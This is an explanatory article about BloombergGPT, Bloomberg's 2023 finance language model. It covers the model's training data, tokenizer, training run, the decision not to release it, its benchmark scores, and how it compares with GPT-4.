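# BloombergGPT, Bloomberg's 2023 language model for finance

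## What is BloombergGPT, and how was it built?

BloombergGPT is a large language model for finance. Bloomberg, the New York company that sells financial data and news, described it in a paper on 30 March 2023 but never released the model. Its size is about 50 billion parameters, the numbers in a model that training adjusts. Bloomberg trained it from scratch on text that was about half financial and half general. Nine people at Bloomberg wrote the paper, one of whom, Mark Dredze, was also at Johns Hopkins University.

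Bloomberg's best-known product is the Bloomberg Terminal, a subscription system for financial data, news and analysis that cost $25,000 a year in 2023, according to The Next Platform, a trade publication. Much of the work behind such a system is extracting facts from text. Sentiment analysis, for example, means judging whether news is good or bad for a company. Named entity recognition means finding the people, places and organisations mentioned in a text. A single large language model could potentially do many of these jobs.

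A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it calculates how likely each possible next token is. In their May 2023 finance workshop slides, also titled *BloombergGPT*, Wu, Irsoy and colleagues (2023) used the example "The cow went to the", for which a model might give "barn" a probability of 57% and "field" 29%. To write text, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation.

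Models learn to do this in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which they predict the next token across a huge body of text. The result is a base model, which continues text well but has not been trained to follow instructions. Developers usually add that ability through instruction tuning, which is further training on prompts and good responses. Fine-tuning is the broader term for training an existing model further on examples of one task or field. A base model can still do useful work through few-shot prompting, in which the user puts a few solved examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. BloombergGPT is a base model, and its developers left fine-tuning for later.

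In early 2023 most large language models were general-purpose, trained on text from many fields. Some researchers had instead built domain-specific models, meant mainly for one field, either by pretraining on that field's text alone, as with the scientific model Galactica, or by adapting a large general model, as with Med-PaLM in medicine. Wu, İrsoy and colleagues (2023) trained BloombergGPT on a mixture of financial and general text from the start. Most of Bloomberg's applications were financial, and earlier domain-specific models had beaten general ones in their own fields, but the company also had a wide range of other language tasks that suited a general model better. The team wanted one model that would lead on financial tests and stay competitive on general ones, and nobody had yet studied whether training on such a mixture would produce it.

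### The training text

The financial half of the training data is FinPile, Bloomberg's private collection of about 1.76 billion English documents, most of them short. (The Next Platform mistakenly printed "million".) FinPile holds 363 billion tokens. The general half comes from three public datasets and adds 345 billion tokens, for a total of 709 billion.

| Part of the training text | Tokens (billions) | Share of total |
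|---|---|---|
| FinPile: web pages | 298 | 42.0% |
| FinPile: news from other publishers | 38 | 5.3% |
| FinPile: company filings | 14 | 2.0% |
| FinPile: press releases | 9 | 1.2% |
| FinPile: Bloomberg's own writing | 5 | 0.7% |
| Public: The Pile | 184 | 25.9% |
| Public: C4 | 138 | 19.5% |
| Public: Wikipedia | 24 | 3.4% |

Contrary to popular belief, Bloomberg's own news, opinion and analysis made up only 0.7% of the total training data. Transcripts of Bloomberg television, which the team counted under news, add another 0.4%. More than four-fifths of FinPile is web pages that Bloomberg's crawler collected from sites with financially relevant content. Bloomberg's main contribution was selecting and maintaining the data. It had spent years choosing sources, recording usage rights, stripping out markup and dating documents. Some of the material was publicly available. Nearly all the filings,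 for instance, came from EDGAR, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's public database, although turning long PDF reports full of tables into clean text takes work.

FinPile's documents date from 1 March 2007 to 31 July 2022, with more text from later years. It has about 12 billion tokens from 2008 and 36 billion from 2021. Because the collection ends in July 2022, the model's newest information about companies and markets was eight months old when Bloomberg announced it.

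The public data includes The Pile, a collection from 22 sources such as computer code, court opinions, medical papers and books, and C4, a cleaned crawl of the web. Both contain old copies of Wikipedia, so the team added one from July 2022. It also removed duplicates from every dataset, which shrank The Pile considerably because its creators had repeated the sources they thought best.

The team chose the even split between financial and general data by judgement rather than from any theory. Gideon Mann, the Bloomberg research head whose group ran the project, conceded in Snorkel AI's *Bloomberg’s Gideon Mann on the power of domain specialist LLMs* (2023) that they had no great way of deciding how much training to devote to Wikipedia and how much to financial data. The split later limited the size of the whole project.

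### The tokenizer

Before training, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Many developers reused the tokenizer from GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. Bloomberg built its own, with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, compared with about 50,000 for GPT-2's.

Unlike most tokenizers of the time, Bloomberg's lets a token cross a space, so a frequent phrase of several words can become a single token. It makes each digit a separate token, which the team hoped would help with numbers. It uses a method called Unigram, which gives every token a probability and can therefore compare different ways of splitting the same sentence, whereas the more usual methods merge fragments by a fixed sequence of rules.

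To build the tokenizer, Wu and colleagues split each of The Pile's 22 parts into 256 chunks, trained a small tokenizer on each of the 5,632 chunks, and merged the results by averaging their probabilities. This produced 7 million candidate tokens, of which they kept the most likely. A larger vocabulary encodes a text in fewer tokens but needs more bits to identify each one. To decide how many tokens to keep, they encoded the C4 dataset with vocabularies of 25,000 to 550,000 tokens and looked for the smallest encoded file. The best size was about 125,000, which they rounded up to the nearest power of two, 131,072.

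On the public text, the tokenizers of three comparable models (BLOOM, GPT-NeoX and OPT) used between 13% and 26% more tokens than Bloomberg's. On an earlier version of FinPile, they used only 10% to 12% more. Using fewer tokens reduces the computation needed for the same text and lets more text fit in each prompt. It also makes it harder to compare models by token count, because a Bloomberg token covers more text on average than most models' tokens.

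### How Bloomberg chose the size

A developer with a fixed amount of computing can train a large model on less text or a smaller model on more. Training takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so with C fixed, doubling one means halving the other. Until 2022, most developers spent extra computing mainly on larger models. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind tested this approach in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by training over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters. They concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, so a developer with ten times the computing should use about three times as many of each. To check this prediction, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed DeepMind's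 Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used the same amount of computing.

Chinchilla's proportions led to a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. The earlier models GPT-3 and Gopher used only one or two, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Later work has broadly supported the finding that parameters and tokens should grow at similar rates. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites one group that found the same pattern but a lower optimal ratio of tokens to parameters for higher-quality data. This matters for FinPile because its data was carefully chosen, though nobody has measured how much.

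Bloomberg began with a budget of 1.3 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one Nvidia A100 graphics processor running for an hour. To save memory, the team planned to discard some intermediate results during training and recalculate them when needed. Recalculating them adds a third to the work, which left three-quarters of the budget, or 975,000 hours, for the rest of the training computation. Each GPU eventually reached about 102 trillion operations per second, so those hours allowed about 3.6 × 10²³ operations.

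The team then fitted lines to two sets of DeepMind's results to estimate the best combination of model size and training data for its computing budget. One set gave 53.0 billion parameters and 1.11 trillion tokens, and the other gave 49.8 billion parameters and 1.18 trillion tokens. Bloomberg had only 709 billion tokens. More general text was easy to find, but more financial text was not, and the team refused to let FinPile fall below half of the total. It therefore chose the largest model it could train on all its text while keeping about 30% of the computing in reserve for failures and restarts. That model had 50 billion parameters, close to the Chinchilla size, but only about 14 tokens of training data per parameter.

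It is hard to say how much this shortfall hurt the model, because DeepMind derived its rule with a different tokenizer. Wu and colleagues left open how well the rule applies to tokens that can span several words.

BloombergGPT is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, and closely follows BLOOM, an open model from 2022. It has 70 layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then refines the result at the current position. Under a published formula for balancing depth against width, a 70-layer model should represent each token by about 7,510 numbers. The team chose 7,680, which divides evenly among 40 parallel attention units and suits the hardware. The model has 50.6 billion parameters: about 33 billion in the feed-forward steps, 16.5 billion in attention, and one billion in the table that holds the vocabulary.

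### The training run and its cost

Bloomberg rented 64 machines from Amazon's cloud service, each with eight A100 processors, 512 in total. At full precision, the model's parameters alone take up about 200 gigabytes, five times the memory of one of these processors. The software therefore spread each copy of the model over 128 processors and ran four copies in parallel.

Training proceeds in steps. At each one the model predicts every next token in a batch of text, the software measures the error, and it then adjusts all the parameters slightly. Bloomberg cut its text into sequences of 2,048 tokens. The first 7,200 steps used 1,024 sequences each:

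7,200 × 1,024 × 2,048 ≈ 15 billion tokens.

The next 132,000 steps used twice as many sequences:

132,000 × 2,048 × 2,048 ≈ 554 billion tokens.

The 139,200 training steps covered 569 billion tokens, about 80% of the collection. That is a little over 11 tokens per parameter, not much more than half of Chinchilla's ratio. At 32.5 seconds a step, training took about 53 days on 512 GPUs, or about 650,000 GPU-hours, half of the original budget.

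The best-known estimate of what BloombergGPT cost to train, $2.67 million, comes from outside Bloomberg. In *Data-centric FinGPT*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) multiplied 651,264 GPU-hours by Amazon's July 2023 list price of $4.10 per hour. They built FinGPT, an open-source alternative, and were arguing that training from scratch costs too much, but the calculation is simple and they offered the result only as a rough guide. Bloomberg may have paid less than the list price. The estimate also covers only the run that produced the final model, not staff, data or earlier failed attempts.

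### The Training Chronicles

Those attempts are unusually well documented. When it announced the model, Bloomberg promised to release its training logs, and a later revision of the paper includes them as an appendix called the Training Chronicles. The team had relied on similar logs from OPT, an earlier open model, and wanted to help others in the same way.

In its first attempt, the team trained the model on FinPile in date order, starting from 2007. It reasoned that future documents would look most like recent ones, and that newer facts should override outdated ones. To track progress, the team measured the model's loss, a number that rises as its predictions get worse, on both the training text and a validation set of held-back documents from July 2022. The team expected a large gap between the two at first, since the model was seeing text from 2007. After a week, however, both losses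 had almost stopped falling. The gap might have closed as the dates advanced, but waiting would have left the team unable to notice other faults for weeks, so it shuffled the text instead. The team never established whether date order had caused the problem, so the attempt is weak evidence about whether the idea could work.

The second attempt improved much faster until about step 12,000, four and a half days in. Then the gradients, which are used to adjust the parameters, began to grow steadily, with occasional spikes, and the validation loss jumped at the same moments. Over four further runs, the team went back to earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model), made smaller updates to the parameters, capped the gradients more tightly and did some of the arithmetic at higher precision, but none of these changes fixed the problem.

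The team narrowed the search by plotting the size of each component's parameters over time. All of them changed smoothly except a set of multipliers in the first layer, which rescale the numbers entering it. These had been shrinking until around step 12,000, when they abruptly began to grow. While investigating, the team found a bug in how weight decay was applied. Weight decay is a common training technique that constantly pulls parameters slightly towards zero. These multipliers start at one and should have been exempt, but they were being pulled towards zero too. The bug did not explain the failure, because a pull towards zero accounts for the shrinking but makes the sudden growth more puzzling.

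So the team started again from scratch with eleven changes at once. Among other things, it fixed the bug, lowered the maximum learning rate (which governs how far each step moves the parameters) from 0.0001 to 0.00006, shuffled the text fully and restored a stabilising component that it had removed near the faulty multipliers. The third run went smoothly for 42 days, interrupted only on day 28, when it reached Amazon's limit on the length of a job. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can tell which of the changes made the difference. This is unfortunate for anyone hoping to reuse the method, though testing the changes one by one would have required many more expensive runs.

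On about day 48, the team noticed that the validation loss had not improved for a week. It returned to step 115,500, reshuffled the remaining text and cut the learning rate by a third. The loss dropped sharply and then went flat again. The team then tried cutting the learning rate further and adding dropout, which randomly discards some of the model's internal signals during training (a tenth in this case), but the loss eventually plateaued in every variant.

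The team also worried about relying on a single month of text, July 2022, to judge training progress, so it built a second validation set from unused training documents. Between steps 115,500 and 133,200 of the original run, the model's predictions got slightly worse on the July 2022 text and slightly better on the second set. Its scores on two general benchmarks fell by about one or two points over the same period. The evidence that learning had stopped completely was therefore mixed, but nothing suggested that large gains were close.

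The team stopped training at step 146,000 and kept the checkpoint from step 139,200 as the final model. By then it had nearly used up its training budget, early test results looked promising, and the remaining fifth of the text would be useful for later experiments. About 140 billion tokens went unused, even though a shortage of text had shaped the whole design.

Mann came to regret the early stop, and told Snorkel AI that "we should have trained a lot longer", perhaps with several passes over the data. Meta had meanwhile published Llama, a family of mostly smaller models that he said were trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Developers since then have often deliberately gone far beyond the Chinchilla ratio. The ratio is meant to find the best model for a given training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards, and a small model trained for longer is cheaper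 to run. That mattered to Bloomberg, which hoped to use its model for many tasks. It is less clear whether BloombergGPT would have improved much with more training, given that its loss had reached a persistent plateau.

### Why Bloomberg did not release the model

Bloomberg did not release the model, mainly to protect its data. Researchers had shown that anyone who holds a model's parameters can extract long passages of its training text. Bloomberg's business rests on selling access to information it has collected over decades, and Wu and colleagues feared that giving out the model would amount to giving out FinPile, its financial training data. Sharing the model only with selected researchers would still carry that risk, since one of them might leak it. They also feared that a model trained on so many press releases, news articles and filings could help someone forge them.

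Although Bloomberg's own writing is a small share of FinPile, other features of the dataset strengthen the first argument. FinPile also contains news that has to be bought and documents available only through services such as the Terminal, and the selection itself is valuable to a competitor. The argument is weaker against a service like the one OpenAI offered for GPT-3, which let outsiders send prompts without giving them the parameters. The team mentioned that option in its survey of release strategies but did not explain why it decided against it.

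Bloomberg kept its model private, as other developers had done, including DeepMind with Chinchilla. Bloomberg's team recognised that outsiders cannot fully evaluate a private model. They can check the arithmetic of its training, but they have to rely on the scores Bloomberg chose to publish to judge its performance.

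## What did Bloomberg's own tests show?

Bloomberg tested its model on 17 financial tasks, five using public data and twelve using the company's own data, and on about 40 general ones. BloombergGPT beat three open models of the time on most of the financial tasks and roughly matched them on the general ones. The details of the tests determine how much these results show about financial training.

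### How the tests worked

Wu and colleagues tested every model as a base model, using few-shot prompting. In a sentiment task, for instance, the prompt contained five solved examples, then a new sentence and a question about its sentiment. The prompts did not describe the task. The team did not use chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. They also did not tune the wording of prompts, because better wording might help one model more than another.

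Where a task had a fixed list of possible answers, the software compared the probabilities the model gave to each one. It did this in three ways: with the raw probability, with a correction for answers the model rates as likely whatever the question, and with a correction for the answer's length. The team reported whichever way worked best for each model and task, which probably inflates all the scores a little.

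To give every model the same prompts, the team ran three rivals itself: GPT-NeoX (20 billion parameters), OPT (66 billion) and BLOOM (176 billion). Training GPT-NeoX took about a third as much computation as training BloombergGPT, OPT about two-thirds, and BLOOM more than twice as much, though only a third of BLOOM's training text was English. The team could not run GPT-3, so it appears only in the general tests, through scores that others had published. Meta's Llama came out while the team was writing the paper, too late to include. ChatGPT and GPT-4 are not in the tests.

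Wu and colleagues first measured how well each model predicted financial documents dated after BloombergGPT's training text. They used bits per byte, a form of loss that is lower when a model gives the actual text a higher probability. Measuring per byte rather than per token keeps the comparison fair, since the models split text into tokens differently. BloombergGPT did best on every type of document, and its lead was largest on company filings, which are mostly PDFs and therefore rare in public datasets. The researchers expected this result and treated it mainly as a sanity check.

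### The public financial tests

The hardest of the five public tests is ConvFinQA, a set of conversations about company earnings reports. *ConvFinQA* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) gives an example based on a table of share-based pay. The first two questions ask for the cost in 2010 (18.1) and the related tax benefit (−6.3). Later questions ask for their sum (11.8), the same sum for 2009 (9.4), and the change between the two years (2.4). About a third of the questions need only a number from the report, and the rest need at least one calculation.

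Two tests concern sentiment. *Good Debt or Bad Debt* (Malo, 2013) introduced the Financial PhraseBank, a set of sentences from news about companies listed in Helsinki. People with knowledge of finance labelled each sentence positive, negative or neutral for an investor. The label can differ from the ordinary tone of the words. For example, news that a company will cut 10,000 jobs sounds bad but may please its shareholders. FiQA uses headlines and short social media posts, and the model has to judge the sentiment towards a particular target. News that one company has taken a contract from another, for example, is good for the first and bad for the second.

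The Headline test uses 11,412 news headlines about gold, which Sinha and Khandait (2020) labelled in nine ways for *Impact of News on the Commodity Market*. Bloomberg turned the labels into yes-or-no questions. The headline "Gold prices to trade higher today: Angel Commodities" mentions a rising price and a future price but not a past one, so the answers to those three questions are yes, yes and no. The last test is named entity recognition in financial agreements filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Given "Steve Jobs is the CEO of Apple", a model should list Steve Jobs as a person and Apple as an organisation.

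The ConvFinQA score is the percentage of answers that exactly match the right one. The other tests use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a model's answers that are right) with recall (the share of the right answers that it found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

For sentiment and headlines, the team calculated F1 for each label and averaged the results, giving common labels more weight. A program can do fairly well on this measure by always giving the most common label. If that label applies to a share *p* of the examples, the program has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1 for it, and an F1 of zero for every other label. Its weighted F1 is then 2*p*² ÷ (1 + *p*). In the PhraseBank test, 577 of 970 sentences are neutral, so always answering "neutral" scores about 44 out of 100. The paper gives the label counts but not this baseline.

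| Public test | BloombergGPT | Best rival | Always the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvFinQA | 43.41 | 36.31 (BLOOM) | – |
| FiQA | 75.07 | 53.12 (BLOOM) | 45 |
| Financial PhraseBank | 51.07 | 50.25 (BLOOM) | 44 |
| Headline | 82.20 | 79.41 (OPT) | 76 |
| Entity recognition | 60.82 | 60.98 (GPT-NeoX) | – |

Wu and colleagues summarised these results as a "win rate" of 0.93. BloombergGPT won 14 of 15 comparisons (five tests against three rival models), losing only to GPT-NeoX on entity recognition. The win rate doesn't reflect the size of each win, which varies a lot. BloombergGPT's lead over BLOOM is less than one point on PhraseBank, equivalent to about eight sentences, and 22 points on FiQA. FiQA has only 235 examples but accounts for more than half of BloombergGPT's average lead over BLOOM.

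BloombergGPT's seven-point lead on ConvFinQA is also substantial, although its score is low. Chen and colleagues found that finance professionals answered 89% of a sample of questions correctly and lay people 47%, while the best system trained for the task reached 69% on the test set. That system's score is only roughly comparable with BloombergGPT's, because it wrote out a calculation for a computer to perform. BloombergGPT had to produce the final number itself, but its prompts included the correct answers to all the earlier questions.

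Small models trained for a single task did much better than BloombergGPT on headlines. A simple classifier based on word frequencies scored above 90 on five of the seven labels for which Sinha and Khandait reported results. *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* (2023) gives a score of 95 for a fine-tuned version of BERT, a much smaller language model from Google. Bloomberg left out results of this kind because the test conditions differed, and limited its claims to large language models. That restriction is fair because those classifiers were trained on thousands of labelled headlines, while BloombergGPT was given five in each prompt. But a company that already has the labelled headlines would get better results from the cheaper model.

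### Bloomberg's internal tests

Bloomberg considered its internal tests a better guide to its needs. Five of them concern sentiment. In three, annotators judged whether a news story, social media post or press conference transcript would raise, lower or not change investors' long-term confidence in a company. The other two cover news about companies' environmental and social policies and news about national economies. Two people labelled each example, and a third settled any disagreement.

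| Internal sentiment test | BloombergGPT | Best rival (OPT in each case) | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company news | 79.63 | 20.98 | 81 |
| Social media | 72.40 | 71.36 | 75 |
| Press conference transcripts | 65.06 | 37.58 | 64 |
| Environmental and social news | 46.12 | 31.44 | 37 |
| Country news | 49.14 | 17.41 | 45 |
| Average | 62.47 | 35.76 | 60 |

These are the largest leads in the paper. The paper's text gives them as at least 25 points on every test except social media, but its table shows a lead of under 15 points on environmental and social news.

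The last column matters for interpreting BloombergGPT's leads, because between 53% and 87% of the examples in each test are neutral. A program that always answered "neutral" would average about 60, only two points below BloombergGPT, and would beat it on company news and social media. The rivals scored so low on company news, where 87% of the stories are neutral, that they must have labeled most of the neutral ones positive or negative. BloombergGPT evidently avoided that mistake, which is useful in itself. It is unclear whether it could also pick out the few stories that matter to investors, because Bloomberg did not publish separate scores for each label.

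On named entity recognition, BloombergGPT averaged 62.63 across seven internal datasets, behind BLOOM's 64.83. It came first only on Bloomberg's own headlines. Wu and colleagues called this test exploratory and argued that such tasks suit other kinds of models better. A few examples also can't convey all the rules that annotators follow. In a headline about new features on Twitter, for instance, "Twitter" might count as a company or as a product.

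The team then made the task harder by asking for the stock market ticker of each company mentioned. For "AAPL stopped using Intel Chips", the right answer is "AAPL, INTC", so the model has to supply Intel's ticker. BloombergGPT averaged 64.83, ahead of OPT with 58.79 and BLOOM with 45.43. It scored highest on six of the seven datasets and lost to OPT on social media, where people often write the ticker themselves and the model can copy it.

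### General tests and demonstrations

Bloomberg used the general tests to check whether training on financial text had made the model worse at other tasks. They included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and BIG-bench Hard, 23 tasks chosen because earlier models had done worse on them than the average person.

| General tests (average score) | BloombergGPT | OPT | BLOOM | GPT-3 (published) |
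|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39.18 | 35.99 | 39.13 | 43.9 |
| BIG-bench Hard | 41.97 | 39.58 | 44.91 | – |
| Reading comprehension | 61.22 | 50.21 | 49.37 | 67.0 |
| Grammar, inference and similar | 60.63 | 58.59 | 58.26 | 63.4 |

BloombergGPT beat OPT in all four groups and BLOOM in three, but it trailed GPT-3 wherever a comparison was possible, even in the group of MMLU subjects that includes finance and accounting (46.4 to 48.8). It solved 1.2% of BIG-bench Hard's multi-step arithmetic problems. The other models did just as badly on these problems, which helps to explain the low ConvFinQA scores.

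The paper also demonstrates three possible uses. The first is translating plain English into Bloomberg Query Language (BQL), the formal language in which Terminal users request data. After three examples, the model turned "Tesla price" into:

`get(px_last) for(['TSLA US Equity'])`

The prompt shows the form of a query but doesn't include Tesla's ticker, which the model has to supply from its training. The second use is suggesting newsletter headlines. Given a short paragraph about an American lawsuit over Google's advertising business, the model produced "Google Sued for Monopoly in Online Ad Market".

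In the third demonstration, BloombergGPT correctly named the chief executives of five companies, while GPT-NeoX and FLAN-T5-XXL, a Google model, got all five wrong. Wu and colleagues said that BloombergGPT made mistakes on other companies, but that they had found no case where it was wrong and a rival was right. Part of its advantage came from newer training text. For Citigroup, GPT-NeoX named Michael Corbat, who had held the job until 2021. The team selected the examples in all three demonstrations, and the paper doesn't report how often the model succeeds at any of these tasks. The demonstrations suggest that the model could be useful, particularly for BQL, but they can't establish how reliable it was.

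### Did the financial data cause the gains?

Wu and colleagues credited their results first to the carefully chosen financial data, then to the tokenizer, and last to the up-to-date architecture. Gideon Mann similarly said in his Snorkel AI conversation that the mix of training data affects results on tests within the field.

The direct way to check the claim would be to train a second model with the same size, tokenizer and amount of computing, but with general text in place of FinPile, Bloomberg's collection of financial text. The paper reports no such model. The omission is understandable because a second full run would have roughly doubled the cost, but a smaller pair of models would have given some indication. The evidence for the claim is instead a comparison with three models that differ from BloombergGPT in size, tokenizer, training time and the age of their training text, as well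 as in the amount of financial text they were trained on.

The scores are mixed evidence that training on financial text helped BloombergGPT. Its lead over OPT and BLOOM is larger on general reading comprehension (11 to 12 points) than on the public financial tests (8 to 10 points). Financial text is unlikely to explain most of the reading lead, so something else probably made BloombergGPT stronger, and it may have raised the financial scores too. The best evidence that the financial data helped is the ticker test. BLOOM was slightly better than BloombergGPT at finding names but 19 points worse at giving tickers, which a model would be expected to learn from financial text. However, OPT came within about six points of BloombergGPT on this test without any special financial training.

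Wu and colleagues acknowledged that the texts used in both the public and internal tests were probably in FinPile, BloombergGPT's financial training data, though without their labels. They replied that some of FinPile is also on the web, so the rival models may have been trained on the same texts. That is a reasonable answer for the public tests, but a weaker one for the internal tests, which include news that Bloomberg buys from other publishers. BloombergGPT could not have memorised the answers from unlabelled texts, but training on those texts may still have helped it.

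Another weakness of the ticker test is that its reference answers came from Bloomberg's own software for linking companies to tickers, which the paper describes as state of the art. The scores therefore measure agreement with that software, including any mistakes it made.

Outsiders cannot settle these doubts by repeating the tests, because the internal datasets and the model are both private. The team said it used private data because finance had no standard benchmark. The closest alternative, a public collection called FLUE, covered few of the relevant tasks and had some poor labels. Private tests were therefore a sensible way for Bloomberg to decide whether the model suited its own needs, but they are much less useful to anyone else deciding whether to copy the approach.

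Later writers have often dropped these qualifications. *Evaluation and Benchmarking Suite for Financial Large Language Models and Agents* (2026) says BloombergGPT "proved" that domain-specific models are more effective for financial tasks. Wu and colleagues at Bloomberg were more careful on at least one point. Their May 2023 workshop slides listed as an open question whether it is better to mix financial and general text from the start, as they had done, or to pretrain a model on general text and then fine-tune it.

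## Did GPT-4 beat BloombergGPT?

GPT-4, OpenAI's general-purpose model, outscored BloombergGPT on four of the five public financial tests, and on two of them by more than 30 points. The comparison was uneven in several ways, but this is unlikely to explain leads that large. Nobody outside Bloomberg can run the company's twelve internal tests, so the result covers only the public ones.

GPT-4 came out before BloombergGPT. OpenAI had announced it by 14 March 2023 (Willison, 2023), 16 days before Bloomberg published its paper. Popular accounts tend to suggest the opposite order. *BloombergGPT, Fine Tuning & Moat building* (Klinger, 2024) quotes Ethan Mollick's summary, which says Bloomberg trained a model "only to find" that GPT-4 beat it on "almost all finance tasks". Bloomberg could not have taken GPT-4 into account when it designed the model, because the final training run alone took 53 days.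 At launch, OpenAI also had a waiting list for developers who wanted to use GPT-4 in their own software, so it is unsurprising that Bloomberg's paper has no GPT-4 scores.

### The study by Li and colleagues

The main comparison is *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, by Xianzhi Li and colleagues at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan AI Research. They published it in May 2023 and revised it in October. The revised study uses eight datasets, including all five of Bloomberg's public tests, to test the versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 available on 7 July 2023. Li and colleagues had no access to BloombergGPT, so they copied its scores from Bloomberg's paper.

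| Public test | GPT-4 (best) | ChatGPT (best) | BloombergGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial PhraseBank | 86 | 79 | 51 |
| FiQA | 88.11 | 78.33 | 75.07 |
| Headline | 86.00 | 74.84 | 82.20 |
| Entity recognition | 56.71 | 51.52 | 60.82 |
| ConvFinQA | 76.48 | 59.86 | 43.41 |

GPT-4 lost to BloombergGPT only on entity recognition, while ChatGPT also lost on headlines. On average, GPT-4 scored 79, ChatGPT 69 and BloombergGPT 63. Even without solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4 scored 83 on PhraseBank, 87 on FiQA and 84 on Headline, all higher than BloombergGPT's scores with five examples. Its zero-example score on entity recognition was only 36.

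Some accounts say GPT-4 won every task. That is wrong on these figures, but it may be an honest mistake based on an outdated score. In June 2023, a comparison table in *PIXIU* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave GPT-4 a score of 83 on entity recognition, the same as in the first version of Li and colleagues' study. With that score, GPT-4 would have won this test too. The revised study follows Bloomberg's set-up more closely and puts the score at 57. *Assessing the Capabilities and Limitations of FinGPT Model in Financial NLP Applications* (2025) still uses the old score as evidence that GPT-4 is superior at extracting financial names.

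### How fair was the comparison?

Bloomberg made its own random splits of PhraseBank and FiQA and did not release them, so Li and colleagues had to make new ones. Using different random splits favours neither side. With 970 test sentences in PhraseBank, chance might move a score by two or three points, but not by 35. FiQA is smaller, with 235 sentences in Bloomberg's test and 223 in the later one. GPT-4's 13-point lead there is still too large to be luck, but ChatGPT's three-point lead could be.

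BloombergGPT's one win is also uncertain. Both teams tested entity recognition on the same 98 sentences, which contain 311 names, and gave the models 20 examples. A four-point difference is small on so few names. Li and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's results varied with the choice of examples, even when the number of examples stayed the same. GPT-NeoX had narrowly beaten BloombergGPT on this test without special financial training, so the result is weak evidence about the value of financial data.

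**Headline categories.** Bloomberg asked nine yes-or-no questions about each headline. Li and colleagues could obtain only a version of the dataset with six, which its creators told them had been filtered further. The change made little difference to the score of a program that always gives the most common answer. It would get about 75 on the six questions, judging by the results Li and colleagues published for each category, and 76 on Bloomberg's nine. ChatGPT's best score was no higher than this program's.

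The wording of one of the six questions probably lowered GPT-4's score. The published results imply that about 97% of the headlines have a tag for "past information", whereas only 82% of Bloomberg's test headlines have the "past price" tag, so the newer tag seems to include past events other than prices. But Li and colleagues asked whether the headline mentioned a *price* in the past, and GPT-4 answered yes for only 58% of the tagged headlines. Its lead of less than four points might have been larger if the question had matched the tag.

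**Earlier answers in ConvFinQA.** Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT a complete solved conversation as an example, as well as the correct answers to all the earlier questions in the conversation it was being tested on. Li and colleagues gave no solved conversation and fed each model's own answers back to it. (Their table wrongly lists BloombergGPT's score as achieved without examples.)

This made the test harder for GPT-4, because one mistake could spoil the rest of a conversation. ChatGPT, for example, added $753 million, $785 million and $1,134 million and got $3,672 million, which is $1 billion too much. GPT-4 still won by 33 points. BloombergGPT had to give the number directly, so GPT-4 may have had an advantage if it wrote out some of its working first, as chat models often do. On FinQA, a related test of single questions, asking for the working raised GPT-4's score from 69 to 78 and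 ChatGPT's from 49 to 64.

**Prompts and scoring.** Li and colleagues told the models what to do, for instance to label a text's sentiment with exactly one of three words, whereas Bloomberg's prompts relied on examples alone, which favours GPT-4. On sentiment and headlines, Bloomberg's scoring method ruled out invalid answers and probably inflated BloombergGPT's scores a little. These differences probably matter less than the models' training.

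**Instruction tuning.** BloombergGPT is a base model, while OpenAI trained GPT-4 further using human feedback on its answers. OpenAI said that without this step the model needs careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". This difference favours GPT-4, and nobody knows how BloombergGPT would have performed after similar training.

Instruction tuning is unlikely to explain GPT-4's whole advantage, however. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) found that the base and tuned versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. It also gives the base version's score on the general test MMLU as 86.4%. BloombergGPT, also a base model, scored 39.18%. The two companies' procedures may have differed in detail, but a gap of 47 points shows that GPT-4 was a much stronger model even before tuning.

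GPT-4's training data could easily have included the answers to four of the five test datasets. All five are public, and those four appeared between 2013 and 2020, while most of GPT-4's training text dates from before September 2021. OpenAI checked for overlap with the benchmarks on which it reported results, which did not include these five. It found that parts of one general benchmark, BIG-bench, had entered the training data by accident. OpenAI did not disclose how it built the training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the financial datasets were in it.

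This could have inflated GPT-4's scores on sentiment and headlines. It is a less convincing explanation for ConvFinQA, which appeared in 2022, although that dataset is based on FinQA, from 2021. BloombergGPT had probably seen some of the test texts too, but without the labels.

### What does PhraseBank measure?

GPT-4's largest lead is on PhraseBank, and may come more from following instructions than from knowing about finance. This is an inference from the pattern of scores, and nobody has tested it directly.

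The four base models in Bloomberg's paper differed greatly in size and training data, but all scored between 45 and 51, barely above the 44 a model would get by always answering "neutral". If financial knowledge were the main obstacle, BloombergGPT should have clearly beaten the others, but it barely beat BLOOM. ChatGPT scored 78 with a short instruction and no examples.

BloombergGPT scored 75 on FiQA, which also asks for positive, negative or neutral, so a base model can evidently handle the format. But only 18 of the 235 FiQA test sentences are neutral, compared with 577 of the 970 in PhraseBank. A model can do well on FiQA by telling good news from bad, whereas PhraseBank depends heavily on recognising news that should not matter to an investor. Five examples may be too few for a base model to work out how the annotators decided which news was neutral.

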